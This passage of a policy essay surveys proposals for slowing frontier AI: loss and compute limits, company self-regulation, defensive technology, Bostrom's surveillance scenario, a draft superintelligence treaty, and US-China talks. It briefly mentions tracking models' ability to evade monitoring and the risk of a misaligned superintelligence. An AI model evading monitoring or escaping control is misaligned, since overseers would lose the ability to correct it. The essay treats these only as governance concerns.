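Developers could also manipulate the measure. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it may otherwise be very capable. More subtly, a developer could make a model assign half its probability at every position to a meaningless token that other software later removed. This would halve the probability of every real token and raise the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would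 then appear to have a loss of 1.45, worse than GPT-3.5's, although its users would notice no difference.

An inspector who could examine the model would easily discover this trick. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless a developer sabotages it. A binding limit would give companies a reason to sabotage it, so the measure is much more useful if evaluators can calculate it themselves.

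Stein-Perlman objects to limits that apply only to finished models, because researchers can keep discovering better methods and save them for later. When the limit ends, or when another country steals the methods, companies could make several years of progress in a few months. He would rather restrict the research itself, mainly by limiting computing power. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules, which goes further than either company proposes.

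Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a specific alternative to loss. Kaplan's reply partly answers him. Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and it plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to evade than one, but they also make it harder to tell when a company has exceeded a limit, unless everyone agrees in advance how to handle conflicts between them.

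### Why a limit on computing power has gaps too

Computing power is easier to observe than intelligence, because large training runs need data centres that inspectors can find. A government could limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

As with the rules that Kembery criticised, the problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of the rate. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and another group of researchers estimated about threefold.

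These rates soon make a fixed limit much weaker. If efficiency doubles every eight months, then after two years a company limited to 10^26 operations can build a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10^26. If efficiency quadruples every year, the figure is 16 × 10^26. A regulator could regularly lower the limit to compensate, but would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, and companies keep most of that information secret.

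A training limit of 10^26 operations per model would not have stopped most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The company trained those models with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer, 机器之心 reported. They included some of the most capable models available at the time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that people tended to overestimate how much computing its models needed.

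Unlike computing power, loss reflects efficiency gains in pretraining, because it measures the result rather than the resources used. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, considered it a much better measure than computing power alone. Neither measure captures what a model gains from better reinforcement learning. A cap on all the computing a company uses for research, which is closer to what Stein-Perlman wants, would restrict some of those gains, since researchers need computers to test new methods. It would also restrict safety research unless the rules made an exception, but an exception would give companies a reason to label as much work as possible safety research.

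### Who should set the pace

All these proposals come from companies that would have to follow them, so it is reasonable to ask whether companies should set their own pace at all. The companies choose what to measure, where to set the limit and when to announce it. A company will find it easier to support a measure if it is still below the limit. Davidmanheim implies that OpenAI's proposal fell short of a good-faith effort, because it left rivals to explain why the rule needed adjusting to be fair.

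Amodei would reply that he is asking governments to pass laws and outsiders to check compliance. He also has a practical reason for involving companies, which have most of the expertise and nearly all the data. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have drawn its loss curve. But if legislators rely on companies for both the evidence and the design of the rules, the result may amount to self-regulation.

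METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company. The assessment concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

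Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing a better training method could speed up the whole industry. METR could at least tell readers that it had relied on evidence they could not see, which is more than most companies' own safety reports offer. Still, the public had to trust METR's judgment on the question that matters most for a speed limit. A government inspector with a legal right to the evidence and a duty to keep it secret would face fewer restrictions from the company.

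Anthropic also continued to develop more capable models while its chief executive argued for a slower pace. Amodei says that AI has been contributing more to building AI, both there and elsewhere, and the company's internal model of November was a substantial advance. He may still be sincere, since a company that slows down alone may only lose customers and researchers to less careful competitors. He wants coordination partly so that developers can slow down without losing a commercial advantage. But promises to slow down if everyone else does will have no effect until somebody enforces them.

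Competition law makes coordination harder. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers would get less and pay more. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly decided to hold back better models, a court might treat the decision as such an agreement, even if they made it for safety. In his September essay, Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

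The legal risk depends partly on how companies limit capability. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that each laboratory could adopt on its own, and a company is normally free to limit itself. Altman hopes that the field can "agree" on common limits, which sounds more like an arrangement that antitrust law restricts. Some suspicion would be reasonable, since companies could save billions by selling their current models for longer instead of paying for new ones. But a limit on capability would affect the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up, which is not usually a cartel's aim.

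Congress could settle much of this by granting a narrow exemption for safety agreements. It could also set the limit itself, so that companies would not need to agree on one. A law would also bind developers that had never joined a voluntary agreement, but only within US jurisdiction. Advocates of a halt under an international treaty consider that a decisive weakness.

### What binds companies now

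No law in the United States or the European Union limits how capable a model may become. Pachocki's common limits have no agreed number, and Amodei describes his legislative plan as an early outline. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the plan voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time.

Existing laws mainly require disclosure and risk management. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states require developers to publish descriptions of their safety practices. California's law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic supported these laws but now thinks transparency is not enough. It also argues that Congress should not override them unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposed framework.

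The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce such risks. It does not limit how soon a developer that meets these requirements may train a more capable model.

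## Defensive technology, surveillance and treaties

An American law cannot bind developers in other countries, and any slowdown eventually ends. Some writers would use the slowdown to build defences. Others have considered how much power governments would need to stop anyone from using a dangerous technology destructively, or have drafted treaties to prevent superintelligence.

### Defences before dangers

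In 2002 Bostrom proposed a principle he calls differential technological development. Under this principle, people should slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. Unlike relinquishment, the principle does not require anyone to give up a technology for ever. Ideally the defence arrives before the danger, but if that is impossible, it should follow as soon as possible.

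Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the principle in 2022 as advice for governments and research funders. They recommended changing the relative timing of technologies that affect one another's risks, and named three kinds to speed up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. They thought funders could sometimes tell in advance which technologies would help, and that the approach could still be useful after a harmful technology had spread.

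In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a more optimistic version, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He shares much of the technology industry's enthusiasm for rapid progress but wants to direct that progress towards inventions that make defence easier than attack, preferably without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

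In a January 2025 update, Buterin added a fallback for AI. He would begin with legal liability for the harm AI does, and if that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. The proposal is surprising from someone who distrusts central authority, and it suggests that he was not confident the defences would be ready in time.

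Monitoring for new diseases is one of Bostrom's examples of protective work. Suppose genetic engineering will be easy enough in ten years for a small group to start a devastating pandemic, and that from then on there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone does. A global monitoring network, with the vaccines and equipment needed to act on its warnings, would take 15 years to build. People would be unprotected for five years, with a total risk of 9.6 per cent. They could close the gap by finishing the network three years sooner and delaying the dangerous techniques by two.

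The warning is useful only if people can act on it. If infections double every five days, a network that detects an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gains about 33 days. But if a vaccine takes 100 days, unchecked infections will double 20 more times before it is ready, multiplying about a million-fold. Masks, clean air and isolation would have to slow the disease in the meantime.

The defence also has to stop nearly all attacks. If it stopped only 80 per cent, the risk would fall to 0.4 per cent a year, which is still 18 per cent over 50 years. Bostrom accepts that differential development cannot by itself solve a long-lasting vulnerability if protection is much harder than destruction.

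### When one advance helps both sides

A funder can pay for better air filters without helping an attacker much. Helping only defenders is harder with a general-purpose technology, because the same improvement can be used for attack and defence. An AI model that can recognise a dangerous new virus from its genetic sequence may also help someone design one.

AI may benefit attackers more than defenders. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), harmful uses of AI are often easier to develop and deploy, while defenders need more sophisticated systems, more cooperation and constant adaptation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar argument about biology in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. The United States also spent heavily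 during the Cold War on missile defense, but could not build a system that would stop every nuclear missile.

Better AI does not guarantee a better defence either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A leading laboratory might therefore be unable to protect people from the misuse of older models.

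Hendrycks and colleagues propose spreading dual-use technologies widely when the technologies favour defence, and restricting those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. That rule works for a vaccine or a pathogen, but a general AI model may favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) therefore proposes basing access on the user instead of the technology. Under this approach, called differential access, developers would promote some cyber capabilities to defenders, manage access to other capabilities, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they told the government about their cryptographic findings and withheld the methods from everyone else. But a developer cannot control access to a model that anyone can download.

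*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is worth asking which side AI favours, because the balance could refer to the cost of attacking, the amount of damage or several other things, and because policymakers should try to shift it towards defence whatever the answer. This is sensible advice for someone choosing what to fund, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to allow a more capable model at all, since that decision depends on whether the defences are likely to be good enough.

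A further problem is that a strategy based on defence has to succeed against every kind of devastating attack that AI makes possible. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting an adequate defence in time. The chance that all ten do is only about 35 per cent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one technology that was catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They have not shown this, since nobody can list the technologies.

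### Why markets supply too little safety

Even when a defence is possible, companies may have little reason to build it. Nielsen points out that many kinds of safety are roughly public goods, which benefit people who have not paid for them, so markets supply too little. For example, suppose cleaner air in an office costs $50 per worker each year. It saves the employer $30 in sick days and saves other people $40 by preventing infections from spreading outside the office. The total benefits exceed the cost by $20, but an employer who counts only its own savings will not buy it.

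A subsidy of a little over $20 would change the employer's mind. For harmful technologies, economists often recommend the reverse, a tax equal to the damage they do to others. Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. He adds that such a tax should also account for the large benefits that AI models, including open-source ones, may bring to people who don't pay for them.

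Such a tax would be much harder to set than a carbon tax. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that cost $10 trillion, the expected damage would be $100 million, but at 1 in 10 million it would be only $1 million. Nobody can currently say which figure is closer to the truth. A rough tax could still encourage companies to look for safer products, and a government could spend the revenue on defences that nobody else would pay for.

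Nielsen thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has explained how to make protective technology profitable. In his view, a deeper form of the alignment problem is how to make markets and other liberal institutions favour such technology without losing most of the benefits of science.

### The High-tech Panopticon

If someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city and no defence existed, governments would have to stop every attack before it happened. Bostrom describes an extreme system for this, called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious scenes to a monitoring station, where an official can speak to the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and other people watch the officials.

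He does not estimate what this would cost. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be under surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP, or $1.12 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system might save money at that price because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officials would have 800,000 false alarms a day to check. The system would also have to catch almost everyone who is dangerous. Suppose 8,000 people would destroy civilization if they could, as Bostrom guesses, and the system stops 99.9 per cent of them. The remaining eight could still devastate civilization if each could kill a billion people, but not if each could kill only 100 million.

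After several cities had been destroyed, people might accept even harsher measures. Bostrom imagines strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom argues that waiting for such a disaster could be fatal. Governments would need years to build the system, but might have only hours or days between the publication of a dangerous discovery and its first use. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on for its own purposes.

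Less drastic measures could deal with particular dangers. Governments could track key biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and require suppliers to know their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. These measures would restrict freedom far less, but they only work for dangers people can foresee.

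### Which powers suit which vulnerabilities

Surveillance within countries would do little to stop governments from using a weapon. Bostrom thinks preventing that would require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. In the "safe first strike" case, a global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could enforce the order by sending inspectors everywhere or by keeping its own arsenal to deter cheating.

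| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: a few people can cause mass destruction | Essential | Needed if some states will not police their citizens |
| Type 2a: powerful states have reasons to attack | Little help, and may do harm | Essential |
| Type 2b: many people each do a little harm | Often unnecessary | Needed to make every state act |
| Type 0: people misjudge a technology | Little help | Useful if reckless actors would ignore a warning |

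Policing may do harm in Type 2a cases because strong states can fight bigger wars. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. In Type 2b cases, the authorities can usually hold polluters responsible afterwards, since dangerous emissions take time to build up. He says less about Type 0, but by his definition people would go ahead with the technology even if they could coordinate, so giving them more power over one another would not help unless somebody recognised the danger.

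If one person could kill billions with a pathogen, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom says other states would then have grounds for complaint, even if the country was well governed and refused because it valued privacy.

### The danger of tyranny

The obvious objection is that a government with these powers might never lose them. Revolts and elections have ended many bad regimes, but a dictator who could see and hear everyone could stop an opposition movement before it began. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes. Under a world government, people would also have no foreign country to escape to or learn from.

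Bostrom says almost nothing about these downsides in his main argument, because he considers them well known. He sketches them near the end, including the risk that a bad world government would never permit an alternative, but does not judge whether the powers would be desirable overall. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in their favour, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

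The comparison is less favourable to surveillance if the aim is to reduce existential risk. Humanity could survive what Bostrom calls devastation, but a permanent global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that devastation has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, that surveillance would prevent it, and that civilization would never recover from one in five such disasters. Surveillance would then remove two percentage points of existential risk. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than two points, it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, even though it might save more than a billion lives.

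Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny by forestalling a worse project that frightened governments would start in a crisis. He also suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. These would make abuse harder, but someone who gained control of all the bodies could remove the safeguards.

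Bostrom says it would be enough for his hypothesis if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency, so his argument doesn't require the global authority to be legitimate. AI might make such dominance possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide, and lists permanent authoritarian rule among the catastrophic risks of AI.

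### The call for a prohibition

People might avoid such a choice by not building the most dangerous technology. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably.

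The signatories hold very different political views. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

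Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no end date and applies to a kind of AI that did not exist, so people could sign it and still support most existing uses of AI. But it does not specify what developers must stop doing now, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Mowshowitz defends this vagueness in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks it is valuable for people to learn how many others oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, and that a statement can show them this without proposing a particular policy.

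### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote a detailed proposal a few weeks later for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. It builds on earlier attempts such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Under the new draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, govern the agreement through an executive council, and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

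The agreement's central rule limits the number of operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

These are low limits. If an AI chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a thousand of them could reach 10^24 in less than 12 days, and ten could reach 10^22 in the same time. Inspectors would therefore have to find groups of chips much smaller than those in the largest data centres. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by tracing sales, watching electricity use and talking to whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check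 whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones.

The draft also bans research into more capable general AI and into methods that would make the agreement impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Authorities would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

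If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. It could eventually disrupt the country's AI development by other means. Such disruption is the most dangerous part of the proposal, because an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. But without a credible threat, a government that thought superintelligence would bring it victory might ignore sanctions.

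Scher and colleagues admit that people would lose useful AI, that inspections might reveal secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers. They argue that the present course carries a greater danger of tyranny, since one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Keeping track of chips and a few thousand researchers would also be much less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags. The restrictions would last until certain conditions were met, including that researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, and that could take decades.

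### Why a national slowdown may be too short

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a deal but nobody enforced it elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for catching up with the frontier as it was then, not for reaching superintelligence.

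The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same reasoning to criticise Amodei's proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland agrees with Amodei about audits and embedded evaluators but not about how much time they would gain. The group thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If safety research needed five years and the lead was six months, the United States could cover only a tenth of the delay alone.

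The group also modelled specific measures, including a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. The estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
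| 14 days for every improved model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland considers the waiting periods useful practice and wants longer ones.

The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It accepts Scher and colleagues' draft as one possible deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

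This plan depends on how Chinese companies would respond to an American pause. If they rely heavily on copying American methods, a pause would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than six months. But a Chinese government that doubted American promises might see the pause as its best chance to get ahead. The plan also gives China a reason to negotiate, because the alternative is a race in which the United States actively works against it, but that threat could also convince China that the offer was never genuine.

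### Falling costs and released models

Like any fixed limit on computing power, the treaty's limits would weaken as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, which would need no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations today. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would then eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

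Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary computing 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Von Neumann's doubts about narrow bans apply here too, so a research ban would probably slow progress without ending it.

Open-weight models are even harder to control because many are already on private computers. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would forbid training them again but could not recall existing copies. Modifying an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one, and Scher and colleagues warn that a better method of modifying models could seriously endanger the agreement.

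Scher and colleagues propose stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If a model could already cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones, which would be more intrusive. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. Amodei has since reported that AI does more of the work of building its successors, so an agreement adopted now might need controls on use that the draft leaves out.

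### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Governments have tried before to control a dangerous general technology by treaty. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

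The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and would not give up the veto. Bostrom notes that most Manhattan Project scientists favoured proposals of this kind but had little influence by then. The two sides disagreed over which should take a risk first, and an AI treaty could fail for the same reason. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with transparency and other inexpensive steps. One advantage of an AI agreement over the Baruch Plan is that neither side would have to give up a monopoly.

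The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was less ambitious and more successful. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons while promising to negotiate disarmament. The others agreed not to acquire any, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty now has 191 parties, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The treaty is part of the reason, although alliances and the difficulty of making fissile material also discouraged many countries.

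Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The world has survived these exceptions, and the treaty counts as a success. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would fail with the same record, since they think even one country with a misaligned superintelligence could be as dangerous as a major nuclear war. It would also require the two leading AI states to give up what they most want, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five nuclear powers it recognizes keep their weapons.

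### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which also include a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, and it is the kind of modest first step that Scher and colleagues recommend.

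US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at a November meeting in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in major military operations that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or merely pressed a button. The agreement also places no limit on how capable either country's AI may become.

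Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the risks of AI needed careful management but that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right, the restrictions could lengthen the American lead and give the United States more time to slow down. But they also give China a reason to hide chips that inspectors would have to find under a future treaty.
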